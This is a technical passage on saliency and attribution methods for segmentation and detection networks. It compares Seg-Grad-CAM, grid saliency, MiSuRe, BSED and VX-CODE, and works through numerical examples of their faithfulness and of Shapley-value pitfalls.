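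Only the first encoder block lies on every path through the network, because its feature maps go both to a skip connection and to the deeper layers. But its features are simple, and Vinogradova and colleagues found that maps from the earliest layers mostly showed edges. Talies and colleagues averaged the maps from several encoder blocks and the bottleneck. Such an average covers more of the paths, but its values no longer divide the output among the positions of any one layer.

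### Bright areas that cannot affect the pixel

A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited area of the image, the pixel's receptive field, but a Seg-Grad-CAM map for one pixel can highlight areas outside that field. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so the selected pixel determines only the weights $\alpha_k^c$. The method then applies these weights to feature maps that cover the whole image.

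For example, if the selected pixel is on the left pedestrian's coat, a feature map that responds to clothing gets a positive weight. The right pedestrian's coat activates the same feature map, so it is highlighted too. But if the right pedestrian stands 200 pixels away and the receptive field extends only 90 pixels, repainting that coat would not change the selected logit at all. Vinogradova and colleagues pointed out this effect. In their map for a road pixel, the highlighted areas were mostly other pixels of the same class.

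They suggested cropping the map to the regions that can influence the selected pixels. This would remove the areas that cannot influence them, but the same averaging also spreads brightness inside the receptive field, where it is harder to recognise.

### Maps without the averaging

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, removed the gradient averaging. Their Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM uses the same formula as DetGrad-CAM, with the sum of the selected logits as the target. At a position that cannot influence the selected pixels, the gradient is zero, so the map is dark there. Seg-XRes-CAM (2023) is an intermediate method that averages the gradient over small windows, whose size the user has to choose.

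Rheude and colleagues compared their method with Seg-Grad-CAM on street scenes, dental X-rays and kidney scans. In a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM's map for "car" also covered trees, sky and parts of the road, while their method's map covered only the cars. The difference was larger for an upper wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour, where only their map highlighted the area around the segmented object.

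These comparisons are visual, cover only a few pictures, and judge a map by how well it matches the object. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that "a visually sharp map can be unfaithful", and that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut. If the network had used the neighbouring teeth to identify the wisdom tooth, the tidier map might have been worse. Rheude and colleagues leave numerical tests to future work. They also note that errors in the predicted mask carry over into the map, and that some segmentations remained unexplained.

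The choice of layer is still a problem after the averaging is removed. A map computed at the bottleneck still leaves out the skip connections. At the last decoder layer, the map becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_{ij} - b)$ inside $\mathcal M$ and 0 outside, which copies the selected part of the mask even more exactly than Seg-Grad-CAM does.

### Do the values add up to the logit?

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, asked for more than a tidy picture. They wanted to compare three versions of a U-Net for driving scenes, which received 1, 3 or 25 bands of light, and a comparison between networks requires maps whose values mean the same thing in each. They therefore required the map for each output pixel $(r,s)$ to sum to that pixel's logit:

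$$\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij,rs} = y^c_{rs}$$

This is a form of completeness with zero as the reference value. Seg-Grad-CAM fails it because it averages the gradient. Suppose a feature map has activations (1, 3) and the logit equals the first activation, 1. The gradient is (1, 0), which averages to 0.5, so the map is (0.5, 1.5) and sums to 2. Without averaging, the map is (1, 0) and sums to 1, which matches the logit.

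In one driving scene from Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, the map with averaging showed nearly every pixel contributing to "road marks". The map without averaging looked much more sensible, but they still did not accept it as reliable. Its total is correct only if a linear approximation fits the layers after the chosen one, and they doubt that it does in a U-Net, which has pooling layers and skip connections. A final ReLU also makes the total wrong by discarding negative contributions. Seg-XRes-CAM fails because it averages within windows, and Score-CAM fails because it takes its weights from a masking experiment rather than from the network's own calculation.

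They gave up on the maps and looked at the 32 feature channels that feed the last layer, together with the layer's weights. A channel that responded strongly to road also responded to parts of the vegetation in the 1-band network, and to a lesser extent in the 3-band one. This fits the networks' IoUs on vegetation, which were 89.3%, 91.9% and 94.1% for 1, 3 and 25 bands. The analysis shows how the last layer forms its scores, but not which parts of the image produced the features.

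A map can also satisfy completeness while only copying the output. At the last decoder layer, the map computed without averaging or the ReLU sums exactly to the selected logits, apart from the bias, but adds no information beyond those logits.

### Numerical comparisons

Hasany and colleagues tested Seg-Grad-CAM at the bottleneck against two methods that change the image. The first is RISE, with each occlusion mask weighted by the Dice score between the original segmentation mask and the one predicted from the covered image. The Dice score is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the original and new masks of a person each cover 2,000 pixels and share 1,600, the score is 0.8. The second is their own method, MiSuRe, which searches for a small region of the image that is enough to reproduce the original segmentation mask.

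Each map was turned into a cut-out of the image, and the network was run again with everything else blacked out. "Dice explained" is the Dice score between the new mask and the original one. "Size" is the number of pixels in the cut-out divided by the number in the segmented object, and smaller is better.

| Images and network | Method | Dice explained | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, U-Net | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 27.4 |
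| | RISE | 1.00 | 26.1 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Abdominal scans, U-Net | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 254 |
| | RISE | 0.66 | 121 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.80 | 11.4 |
| Abdominal scans, TransUNet | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 89 |
| | RISE | 0.60 | 118 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.78 | 12.6 |
| COCO photographs, DeepLabv3 | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| | RISE | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.81 | 0.2 |

Hasany and colleagues tried two thresholds for Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE. For Seg-Grad-CAM, the table shows the higher of its two Dice scores. For RISE, it shows the result at the threshold that gives the closer size on the synthetic images and the smaller cut-out elsewhere.

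The synthetic images give the clearest comparison because Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE kept almost the same amount of each image. The pixels RISE kept were enough to reproduce the mask nearly perfectly, unlike those Seg-Grad-CAM kept. RISE also did better on the scans, and for the U-Net it needed less than half as many pixels. Seg-Grad-CAM came close to RISE only on COCO.

RISE and MiSuRe had an advantage over Seg-Grad-CAM because RISE weights its masks by the Dice score and MiSuRe maximises a version of it, while Seg-Grad-CAM explains a sum of logits. The very large sizes for the scans also come partly from averaging ratios over tiny organs. An image of 224 × 224 pixels can hold 254 copies of an organ only if the organ covers fewer than 200 pixels.

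The result for TransUNet, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer, is harder to excuse. A cut-out 89 times the size of the organ gave a Dice score of only 0.10, compared with 0.43 on the U-Net. Hasany and colleagues conclude that users should be careful when applying Grad-CAM methods to transformers. Seg-Grad-CAM is still by far the fastest method, taking 0.07 seconds per image, compared with about 3 for MiSuRe and 52 for RISE.

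### Feature-map methods without gradients

Some variants of Grad-CAM replace the gradient with a direct measurement of how each feature map affects the score. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the image and weights the feature map by the resulting score. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and measures how much the score drops. Because neither method needs a derivative, the score for segmentation can be the mean logit or the Dice overlap with the original mask. Eigen-CAM uses only the first principal component of the feature maps, so it gives the same map for every class and every set of output pixels.

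The Dice score does not reliably distinguish a small object that has shifted slightly from one that has disappeared. If a 5 × 5 patch moves sideways by one pixel, its Dice score with the original patch falls to 0.8. If it moves by five pixels, the score is 0, the same as if the patch had disappeared. A feature map that shifts a crack tip slightly can therefore get the same weight as one that the whole detection depends on.

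Talies and colleagues compared these methods with the gradient-based ones on their crack-tip network. They tracked the Dice score while adding noise to the input in the order given by each map, and again while restoring the input step by step. They also measured how few pixels brought the score back to 0.8. The gradient-based methods did significantly better on all of these measures, and Score-CAM appeared unsuitable for the task. The gradient method did worse in the comparison by Hasany and colleagues, but Talies and colleagues used encoder layers instead of the bottleneck alone, and the competing methods in their test weighted feature maps instead of changing the image freely. They tested a single network and warn that the ranking may not apply to other networks.

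They then trained networks to produce Grad-CAM++ maps that matched a chosen pattern, using four patterns and ten networks for each. Two patterns followed the physical stress around the crack tip, and two lay in corners of the image that should not matter. The networks trained on the corner patterns segmented about as well as ordinary networks, with validation losses of 0.70 and 0.72 compared with 0.72. Their maps moved towards the corners, but matched the corner patterns less closely than the other networks' maps matched the stress patterns. In principle, a developer can therefore alter what a map shows without losing accuracy.

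The difference also appeared in the deletion test, where a smaller area under the Dice curve means a more faithful map. The area rose from 0.47 to 0.59 for one corner pattern and from 0.52 to 0.55 for the other, but fell from 0.51 to 0.36 and from 0.47 to 0.31 for the stress patterns. However, networks with faithful, plausible maps were not always dependable. On unfamiliar data, networks trained with a simple on-off version of the stress pattern marked exactly one crack tip in 94% of samples, compared with 86% for ordinary networks. Networks trained with the graded version, which gave the most faithful maps, did so in only 67%.

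### The object's own pixels

A user may want to know which of an object's own pixels support its mask, such as those on a pedestrian, or which parts of the surroundings do, such as a bicycle next to a rider. A saliency map for the whole photograph shows both together, and the object is usually brighter than everything else.

MiSuRe starts with a cut-out in the shape of the predicted mask and widens it until the network's new mask reaches a Dice score of 0.9 with the original. It then uses gradients to shrink the cut-out, with penalties for size, ragged edges and changes in the segmentation. For COCO objects, a fifth as many pixels as the object contains were enough for a Dice score of 0.81, and the pixels kept often traced the object's boundary. For organs in the scans, the network needed more than the organ itself. It also needed more surroundings, relative to the object's size, for small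 objects than for large ones. Hasany and colleagues suggest that a network needs more context to separate organs because they resemble the tissue around them, but say this requires further investigation.

The boundary result could also arise because the network follows the edge of the cut-out. A train-shaped cut-out on a black background shows the network a train's outline, whatever pixels are inside. Filling the same shape with road would test this, because a network that relied on the train's own pixels should not label the road "train".

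The mask's resolution also matters. On COCO, doubling it from 112 × 112 to 224 × 224 shrank the cut-out from 1.6 times the object's size to 0.2 times, with almost the same Dice score. An optimiser that controls every pixel may find scattered patterns that trigger the network artificially, so a small cut-out does not necessarily show what the network uses in an ordinary photograph.

### Grid saliency and the surroundings

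Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, isolated the surroundings. The user selects an output region $R$, such as a rider, and a class $c$. The method looks for the smallest part of the image that must stay visible for the network to keep its confidence inside $R$:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{\big\lVert R\circ \max\big(f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde x_M),\,0\big)\big\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

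The mask $M$ has values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), $f_c$ is the map of probabilities for class $c$, and $\tilde x_M$ is the image with the mask applied. The first term grows with the visible area. The second is the average drop in probability inside $R$. The maximum with zero prevents a mask from scoring better by making the network more confident than it was on the original image.

To explain only the surroundings, Hoyer and colleagues keep the object visible at all times. They define $x_R$ as the object alone on a plain background, and let the mask restore the rest:

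$$\tilde x_M = x\circ M + x_R\circ(1-M)$$

Suppose hiding all the surroundings of a rider lowers the average probability of "rider" from 0.9 to 0.5, and the method minimizes a loss equal to the drop from 0.9 plus a penalty of 0.01 for each visible cell of the mask. Revealing the bicycle takes 12 cells and raises the probability to 0.85. The loss falls from 0.40 to 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so the method keeps the bicycle. Revealing 20 more cells of road would regain the last 0.05 but add a penalty of 0.20, so the road stays hidden.

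The mask is coarse, with 4 × 4 cells for the synthetic images and 16 × 32 for street scenes, to keep the optimiser from finding artificial patterns. Hoyer and colleagues also trimmed a thin border from the output region so that artefacts at the edge of the cut-out would not affect the result.

### A planted background cue

The synthetic test used handwritten digits on textured backgrounds, with one texture in the upper half of each image and another in the lower half. In the biased training sets, images containing one chosen digit always included a particular texture. In the strong version, that texture appeared only with that digit, while in the weak version it sometimes appeared with others too. Hoyer and colleagues first confirmed that the networks had learned the bias by showing that they segmented the chosen digit less well on images where the texture was not tied to it.

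Each method then had to find the half of the background that contained the linked texture. Grid saliency placed more than 90% of its context saliency there. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients placed about half there, no better than chance. Integrated gradients showed more context saliency for biased digits than for unbiased ones, but the values for unbiased digits were also high.

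As in the marker experiment with D-RISE, the researchers knew the cause because they had planted it. The comparison is not entirely fair to integrated gradients, because their version left out the multiplication by the change in each pixel and took absolute values, so it lost completeness and the direction of each effect.

Grid saliency finds only context that supports the chosen class. A network biased towards nines also segmented fours less well, probably because the texture linked to "nine" counted against "four", but the context maps for fours did not show this. Grid saliency can also miss redundant evidence. If a helmet alone is enough for the network to label a person "rider", the context mask is empty, even if the bicycle would be enough for that label without the helmet.

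### Riders and bicycles

Hoyer and colleagues then applied the method to 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using the network DeepLabv3+. They used the true labels to identify the classes in the visible context, and compared these with the classes in a band around each object to test whether the method was selective. For riders, the bicycle made up a far larger share of the visible context than of the band, while road, vegetation and buildings made up a smaller share.

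They also compared correct and incorrect predictions:

| True class | Predicted class | Share of context saliency on bicycles | On buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

In one picture, the network labelled a rider's legs correctly but labelled the upper body "person". The map for the legs highlighted the bicycle, and the map for the upper body did not. One map for the whole rider would have hidden this difference. It fits a network that uses bicycles to tell riders from pedestrians.

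The table cannot show on its own that bicycles cause the errors, because people whom the network mistakes for riders may stand near bicycles more often. Comparison with a surrounding band would help to separate these explanations, but the error table does not include it. The samples are also small and selective. The main analysis in the study of correct and incorrect classes together covered only 39 images with riders and 16 with motorcycles, after the researchers excluded small objects, empty masks and cases in which the optimisation recovered less than 90% of the original confidence. The percentages therefore describe objects for which context mattered, and do not show how often it matters.

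In one example, a network labelled a cow on a road as "horse", and grid saliency highlighted the surroundings. When Hoyer and colleagues replaced the surroundings with a plain background, the network labelled the animal "cow". This is direct evidence that the surroundings caused the error in that picture, although a plain background is also an unusual setting for a cow.

### The tree and the sky

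Vinogradova and colleagues' map for a whole image is harder to interpret. They asked Seg-Grad-CAM to explain the class "sky" with a bottleneck layer and all output pixels, and the brightest area was a tree. They suggested that the tree may be highly informative for predicting sky. This is plausible, since trees often stand against the sky, but the method could produce the same picture for other reasons:

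- The output pixel set includes the tree's own pixels. The tree may raise the sky logit there, for example because sky shows between the branches, without making the network label them "sky" and without helping any real sky pixel.
- A feature that responds to fine dark shapes against a bright background may earn its weight at the edge of the sky. The averaging then lights up every place where this feature is active, including the middle of the tree.
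- Each bottleneck cell combines information from a wide area, so a cell on the tree may carry information about the sky beside it.

Restricting the set to pixels that the network labelled "sky" would rule out the first explanation, and computing the map without averaging would address the second. Neither would show that the tree affects the network's output, because testing that requires changing the tree and running the network again.

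The tester would fix the set of sky pixels from the original photograph, leaving out those right next to the tree. An image editor would replace the tree with something plausible, such as a building, because a black shape would introduce a new outline. The tester would then measure how much the sky logits change relative to those of the competing classes. Probabilities would be a poor choice because a clear sky may already have a probability near 1.

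Since any edit might disturb the network, the tester would also have to replace an equally large area at a similar distance from the sky, such as part of an existing building, as a control. If, across many photographs, removing the tree lowered the sky logits by 1.5 on average and the control edit lowered them by 0.1, the tree would be supporting evidence for the sky prediction. If both edits had the same effect, the tree's brightness in the map would be an artefact. The tester could also check sky pixels whose receptive fields do not reach the tree, because their logits should not change.

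The same approach works in medical images, where the natural unit is an organ or a lesion. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) criticises many existing medical imaging explanations for working mainly on pixels rather than anatomically meaningful regions.

### Transformers and promptable networks

Receptive fields don't help explain a transformer that exchanges information across the whole image, because every output pixel can depend on every part of the input. Methods that change the image still work, as MiSuRe's results on TransUNet show.

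Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) developed a newer method of this kind, SEAMS, in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. Like grid saliency, it optimises a mask that preserves a chosen output. It fills the hidden areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the image, which avoids large black areas. It also rotates, crops and recolours the result during the search, so the mask cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The masks hardly changed between random starting points, but different networks often needed different parts of the same image. Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on vision transformers and convolutional networks that classify or encode whole images, so its value for segmentation masks is unproven.

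Their paper distinguishes sensitivity from sufficiency, and the distinction also applies to segmentation. A gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change, while an optimised mask shows a set of pixels that is enough to keep the output. If either the bicycle or the helmet is enough for the label "rider", a sufficient mask may show only one of them. The dark areas in such a mask are unnecessary given the visible ones, but the network may still use them.

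Promptable networks need a different target. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a rough mask. *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) explains that SAM returns a mask without a class label, so there are no person logits to sum. The nearest equivalent is the sum of the pixels' scores for belonging to the mask. A saliency map for that sum is meant to explain why these pixels belong to the object the user pointed at.

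The mask depends on the prompt as well as the image. A click on the left pedestrian's coat might select the coat or the whole person, and a click on the shoe might select something else. An attribution map over the image alone leaves out the click's contribution, just as a coordinate map leaves out the anchor's. Moving the click within the pedestrian while keeping the photograph fixed would show how much the mask depends on the click. If the mask stays the same for every click, the user can fix one click and study the image. Otherwise, a map for one click explains only that click's mask.

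## Shapley values and interactions for detectors

An optimised mask can leave out evidence that would have supported the detection just as well as the evidence it shows. Shapley values give such interchangeable evidence equal credit. For a detector, they are defined by a game whose players are regions of the image. The value function $v(S)$ is a score for the detection when only the regions in $S$ are visible and the others are hidden.

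*Explain to Fix* (2018), an early example, approximated Shapley values to find image features that make detectors fail. Hogan and Aouf (2025) developed *DetDSHAP*, a Shapley method for detectors on drones. The methods below use D-RISE's match score, with small changes, as their value function.

### A fair division of one score

Four axioms determine the Shapley value. Two are linearity and completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. The other two require zero attribution for a region that never changes the score, and equal attribution for two regions that have the same effect on every combination of other regions.

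These axioms guarantee that the user's chosen score is divided fairly, but not that it measures what the user wants to know. In the earlier example, where another person is close behind the left pedestrian, the match score is 0.9 whenever the left pedestrian is visible, 0.36 when only the person behind is visible, and 0 when both are hidden. The left pedestrian's Shapley value is (0.9 + 0.54)/2 = 0.72, and the other person's is (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18. This division satisfies all four axioms, but the person behind gets a fifth of the total only because the best match can switch to their box.

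A Shapley map also mixes effects on place and class, because the match score combines them. Suppose hiding the pedestrian's feet halves the IoU and hiding the face halves the class similarity. The score is then 1 with both visible, 0.5 with only one visible and 0.25 with neither. The feet and face each get a Shapley value of 0.375, so the map doesn't distinguish their effects any more than a D-RISE map does.

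The shares also depend on how the user divides the photograph. If either the head or the torso is enough for a score of 1, each gets 0.5. If the torso is split into two regions and either is also enough, all three regions get 1/3 and the torso's total rises to 2/3. *SABSE* (2026) uses segments from the Segment Anything Model as players, so that the regions match meaningful parts of the photograph. This should make the maps easier to read, but the segmentation model's borders then affect how much credit each part gets.

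### BSED

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) designed the Baseline Shapley-based Explainable Detector (*BSED*) to produce a map whose values are positive or negative contributions to a score. The score is the IoU multiplied by the detector's score for the target class. They preferred this product to D-RISE's cosine similarity because unrelated classes cannot affect it. BSED fills hidden regions from a baseline input, a black image, whereas the SHAP software averages the model's output over other values of the hidden inputs. This average depends heavily on the dataset.

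An exact calculation would need every subset of regions. BSED uses random masks at $K$ levels of visibility instead. With $K = 4$, the masks leave 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the image visible. At each level, the program compares the average score $f$ when a patch is visible with the average when it is hidden, and then averages these differences:

$$a_i \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_k[f\mid i\ \text{visible}]-\mathbb{E}_k[f\mid i\ \text{hidden}]\Big)$$

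It then divides the result evenly among the pixels of the patch. If the masks hide patches independently, the average approaches the exact Shapley value as the number of levels grows.

With $K = 1$, the only visibility level is 50%, and the difference in brackets is the D-RISE map minus its constant background. Kuroki and Yamasaki confirm that the two methods then rank the pixels in the same order, given the same masks and scores. BSED adds the other visibility levels, which matter because no single level suits every object.

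Even with four levels, BSED's attributions can fall short of the Shapley values. Suppose any one of five parts of the pedestrian is enough for a score of 1, so each part should get 0.2. A part changes the score only when the other four are hidden, which happens in 41% of cases when 20% of the image is visible, but in only 0.16% when 80% is visible. Averaged over BSED's four levels, each part gets 0.14, and the five shares add up to 0.71 instead of 1. With $K = 1$ they add up to 0.31. Most of the missing credit comes from nearly black images, which the chosen levels leave out.

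Kuroki and Yamasaki measured this gap on COCO photographs with YOLOv5s, a small detector. The completeness error in the table is the average difference between the map's sum and the unmasked image's score.

| Method | Share of map inside the box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.205 | 0.035 | 0.636 | – |
| BSED, $K=1$ | 0.211 | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.511 |
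| BSED, $K=2$ | 0.227 | 0.034 | 0.660 | 0.298 |
| BSED, $K=4$ | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.667 | 0.184 |

The error falls as levels are added but does not disappear. No score exceeds 1, so an error of 0.184 is at least 18% of the average score.

With four levels, BSED did better than D-RISE on insertion, but the difference on deletion was not statistically significant. BSED took 174 seconds per map on an Nvidia V100, compared with 47 seconds for D-RISE. Computation grows in proportion to $K$, so the four-level version uses about four times as many masks as the one-level version. Part of its advantage over D-RISE could therefore come from reduced speckle. Giving D-RISE the same number of detector runs would show whether it does.

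The test of the axiom that irrelevant regions get zero attribution is less convincing. Kuroki and Yamasaki hid one patch at a time and looked at the attributions of patches that changed the score by less than 0.005. The average attribution was 0.33 for D-RISE and 0.0000014 for BSED. But BSED divides the score among all the pixels. A score of 0.6 spread evenly over a 600 × 600 image would give each pixel 0.0000017, so BSED's average is not close to zero on its own scale. Hiding one patch at a time also can't distinguish irrelevant regions from regions that can substitute for each other. If either the head or the torso is enough for the detection, hiding only the head doesn't change the score, yet the head's correct Shapley value is half the score.

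In several examples, BSED's negative values helped identify pixels that contributed to a detector's mistake. YOLOv5s had labelled a dog "horse", so Kuroki and Yamasaki made a map for "dog" and blacked out the pixels with the most negative values. The label changed to "dog" after they had blacked out a few pixels. In another photograph, covering parts of the background let the detector find a person it had missed. Running the detector on the edited picture directly tests whether those pixels mattered in that picture. This can't be used to correct a detector in use, because the user must already know that the animal is a dog.

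A user could separate location from class by adding the overlap and the class score instead of multiplying them. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that BSED's map would then be the sum of one map for the overlap and one for the class score, provided both numbers come from the same proposal.

A second paper by Kuroki and Yamasaki, *Fast Explanation Using Shapley Value for Object Detection* (2024), presents FSOD, a method that also estimates Shapley values for detections. It addresses the trade-off in which more accurate maps take more computation.

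### Equal shares from opposite evidence

Even an exact Shapley map can hide a difference that matters. The table shows two games with two patches each, in which the score is 0 when both patches are hidden:

| Evidence | Either patch alone | Both patches | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Complementary | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

In the redundant game, a patch adds 0.7 to the score when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, which averages to 0.4. In the complementary game, it adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so the average is the same and the two maps are identical. But covering one patch in the full photograph would lower the score by 0.1 in the redundant game and by 0.7 in the complementary one. A developer therefore cannot tell from the map whether the detector will still find a pedestrian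 whose legs are behind a parked car.

The interaction separates the two games. For two patches, it is the score of the pair minus what each achieves alone:

$$I(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

With more patches in the game, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ is the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single player, minus the Shapley value that each patch has in a game without the other.

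Interactions, like the shares, depend on the value function. In the example of the feet and the face, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, although the feet affect only the box and the face affects only the class. It is positive because the match score multiplies the box and class terms. If the value function were the logarithm of the score, the interaction would be 0.

### VX-CODE

Yamauchi and colleagues designed VX-CODE to find patches that matter together. They presented it at the CVPR conference in June 2026. The insertion version starts with a blank image. At each step $k$, it adds the $r$ patches that raise the match score most, given the set $\mathcal B_{k-1}$ of patches that are already visible:

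$$B_k = \arg\max_{|B|=r} v(\mathcal B_{k-1}\cup B)$$

The deletion version starts with the full photograph and removes the patches whose loss lowers the score most.

Suppose $r = 1$ and insertion has already revealed one of the two redundant patches, for a score of 0.7. The other would add only 0.1, so the program picks a patch elsewhere that adds 0.15. Complementary patches are harder to find this way because each scores only 0.1 alone, and the program first picks an unrelated patch that scores 0.15. With $r = 2$, the program tests pairs and finds the score of 0.8 at once. Deletion has the opposite weakness, because removing one of the redundant patches from the full photograph lowers the score by only 0.1, while removing one of the complementary patches lowers it by 0.7.

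Yamauchi and colleagues saw the effect of $r$ in a photograph of a mug. Inserting single patches left out the rim and the handle in the early steps, while inserting groups of two or three added them sooner.

The link to game theory comes from "self-context" values, which Sumiyasu (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, had used for classifiers to reduce the number of network runs from exponential to quadratic. The self-context Shapley value of a set compares it only with the blank image, $\phi^{\mathrm{sc}}(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing)$. When the program considers adding a patch $b$ to the visible set $\mathcal B$, it treats $\mathcal B$ as one player, and

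$$\phi^{\mathrm{sc}}(\mathcal B\cup b) = \phi^{\mathrm{sc}}(\mathcal B) + \phi^{\mathrm{sc}}(b) + I^{\mathrm{sc}}(\mathcal B, b)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest total score also has the highest sum of its own value and its interaction with the visible set. This is an algebraic identity, and the program computes only the total score.

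The interaction term is harder to interpret for three or more players, because its definition subtracts the values of all smaller subsets, which counts the same effects several times. If three patches each add 0.1 independently, the formula starts with 0.3 for the trio, then subtracts 0.3 for the single patches and 0.6 for the pairs. The result is −0.6, even though the patches do not interact. The search is unaffected because it does not use this number.

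Yamauchi and colleagues state that their self-context values violate some of the axioms, including efficiency, and were not meant to approximate Shapley values. They also define an index that comes closer to the axioms. It adds patches in the order that keeps the score as high as possible throughout, and credits each patch with the gain it brings when added. These gains sum to the full score, and a patch with no effect gets 0, but interchangeable patches can get different credit. In the redundant game, the first patch added gets 0.7 and the second 0.1, while in the complementary game the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.7. The proof that the index is linear assumes a fixed order, although different scores can have different best orders. VX-CODE is not guaranteed to find the best order, because it looks only one step ahead.

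### Limits on the search

For the left pedestrian, VX-CODE would divide the photograph into 16 × 16 patches and consider the roughly 50 in and around the box. Adding these patches one at a time takes 50 detector runs for the first step, 49 for the second and so on, or 1,275 in all. The first step alone would take 1,225 runs to try every pair of patches and 19,600 to try every group of three.

Two limits reduce this number. The program forms groups only from the 30 patches that have the largest effect when added alone, which leaves 435 pairs. It also stops forming groups once it has chosen a tenth of the patches, and adds the rest one by one. With $r = 2$, the limits together cut the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds on an Nvidia A6000, with little change in the test scores. But the limit of 30 works against the method's purpose, because two patches that have an effect only together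 may both miss the shortlist, and then the program never tests them as a pair.

VX-CODE turns the order of the patches into a heat map. In the insertion version, the first patch gets a brightness of 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the score reached before it was added. If the program picks the two patches first, their brightness is 1 and 0.3 in the redundant game, and 1 and 0.9 in the complementary game. The heat map can therefore distinguish the two games, which a Shapley map cannot do. However, a patch's brightness depends on the score before it was added, not on how much the patch raised it. A patch of empty road that the program picks while the score is still 0.1 gets a brightness of 0.9. The scores after each step would show that the road added nothing, so a user needs them as well as the heat map.

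### A detector that needed a marker

The biased detector from the earlier comparison of gradient maps, which relied on a marker outside the box, shows why the distinction matters. Yamauchi and colleagues trained this detector, a DETR, on seven classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and sofas. The marker appeared in 70% of the training images. The other 30% contained objects of the same classes without markers or labels, so the detector learned to treat them as background. It was supposed to detect an object only in combination with the marker. Its mean average precision was 83.4% on test images with markers and 34.7% on those without, so it depended heavily, but not completely, on the marker.

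A simple game suggests why maps of separate contributions, such as D-RISE's, tended to highlight only the marker. Suppose the score is 1 when the marker and at least one of four patches of the aeroplane are visible, and 0 otherwise. If these five parts are revealed in random order, the marker raises the score to 1 unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.8. The four patches share the remaining 0.2 equally, with 0.05 each. The marker is therefore 16 times as bright on the map as any patch, although the detector needs both the marker and a patch. D-RISE's half-hidden images give almost the same ratio, 15 to 1. The division is fair, but a reader would probably conclude that the detector ignores the aeroplane.

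VX-CODE's insertion version has to reveal both parts before the score can rise, and its maps highlighted both. It had the best insertion score for six of the seven classes, measured on 50 detections per class. D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ did better on deletion, because covering the marker is enough to lose the detection. The D-RISE map would therefore be useful to a developer who wants to know how to break the detector, but VX-CODE would better show what the detector needs.

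The comparison included no Shapley method such as BSED. In a separate test on 100 detections from an ordinary DETR, VX-CODE did better than Shapley values estimated from 200 random samples. Estimates from so few samples are noisy, so the result does not show how well exact Shapley values would have done.

### The case against SHAP scores

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, which comes from research on explanations with logical guarantees, makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that the Shapley scores in common use can mislead even when they are calculated exactly.

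One of their examples is a regression model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The prediction to explain has both inputs at 1. SHAP's value function is the average output over the unknown inputs:

| Known inputs | Average output | Output with unknown inputs set to 0 |
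|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the value function is the average output, learning the first input raises the value by 0.25 when nothing else is known and lowers it by 0.25 when the second input is known. The first input's Shapley value is therefore 0, while the second's is 0.25. Yet the output cannot change unless the first input changes. Researchers have found the same problem in continuous models.

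This criticism applies to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, which the researchers keep in their own alternative. BSED and VX-CODE do not average over a dataset, so the example does not apply to them directly. However, a fixed baseline does not always solve the problem. In the last column of the table, the irrelevant second input still has a higher Shapley value (1) than the first (0.5).

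VX-CODE's match score reaches its maximum of 1 on the full photograph, because there it compares a detection with itself. If a region keeps the score at 1 whatever else is hidden, adding that region can never lower the score. Its positive and negative effects therefore cannot cancel to 0, as they did for the first input. BSED's score can rise when a region is hidden, because the class score can rise. Suppose BSED's score is 0 for a black image, 0.45 whenever region A is visible, and 0.9 when only region B is visible. Region A then gets 0 and region B gets 0.45, as in the regression example.

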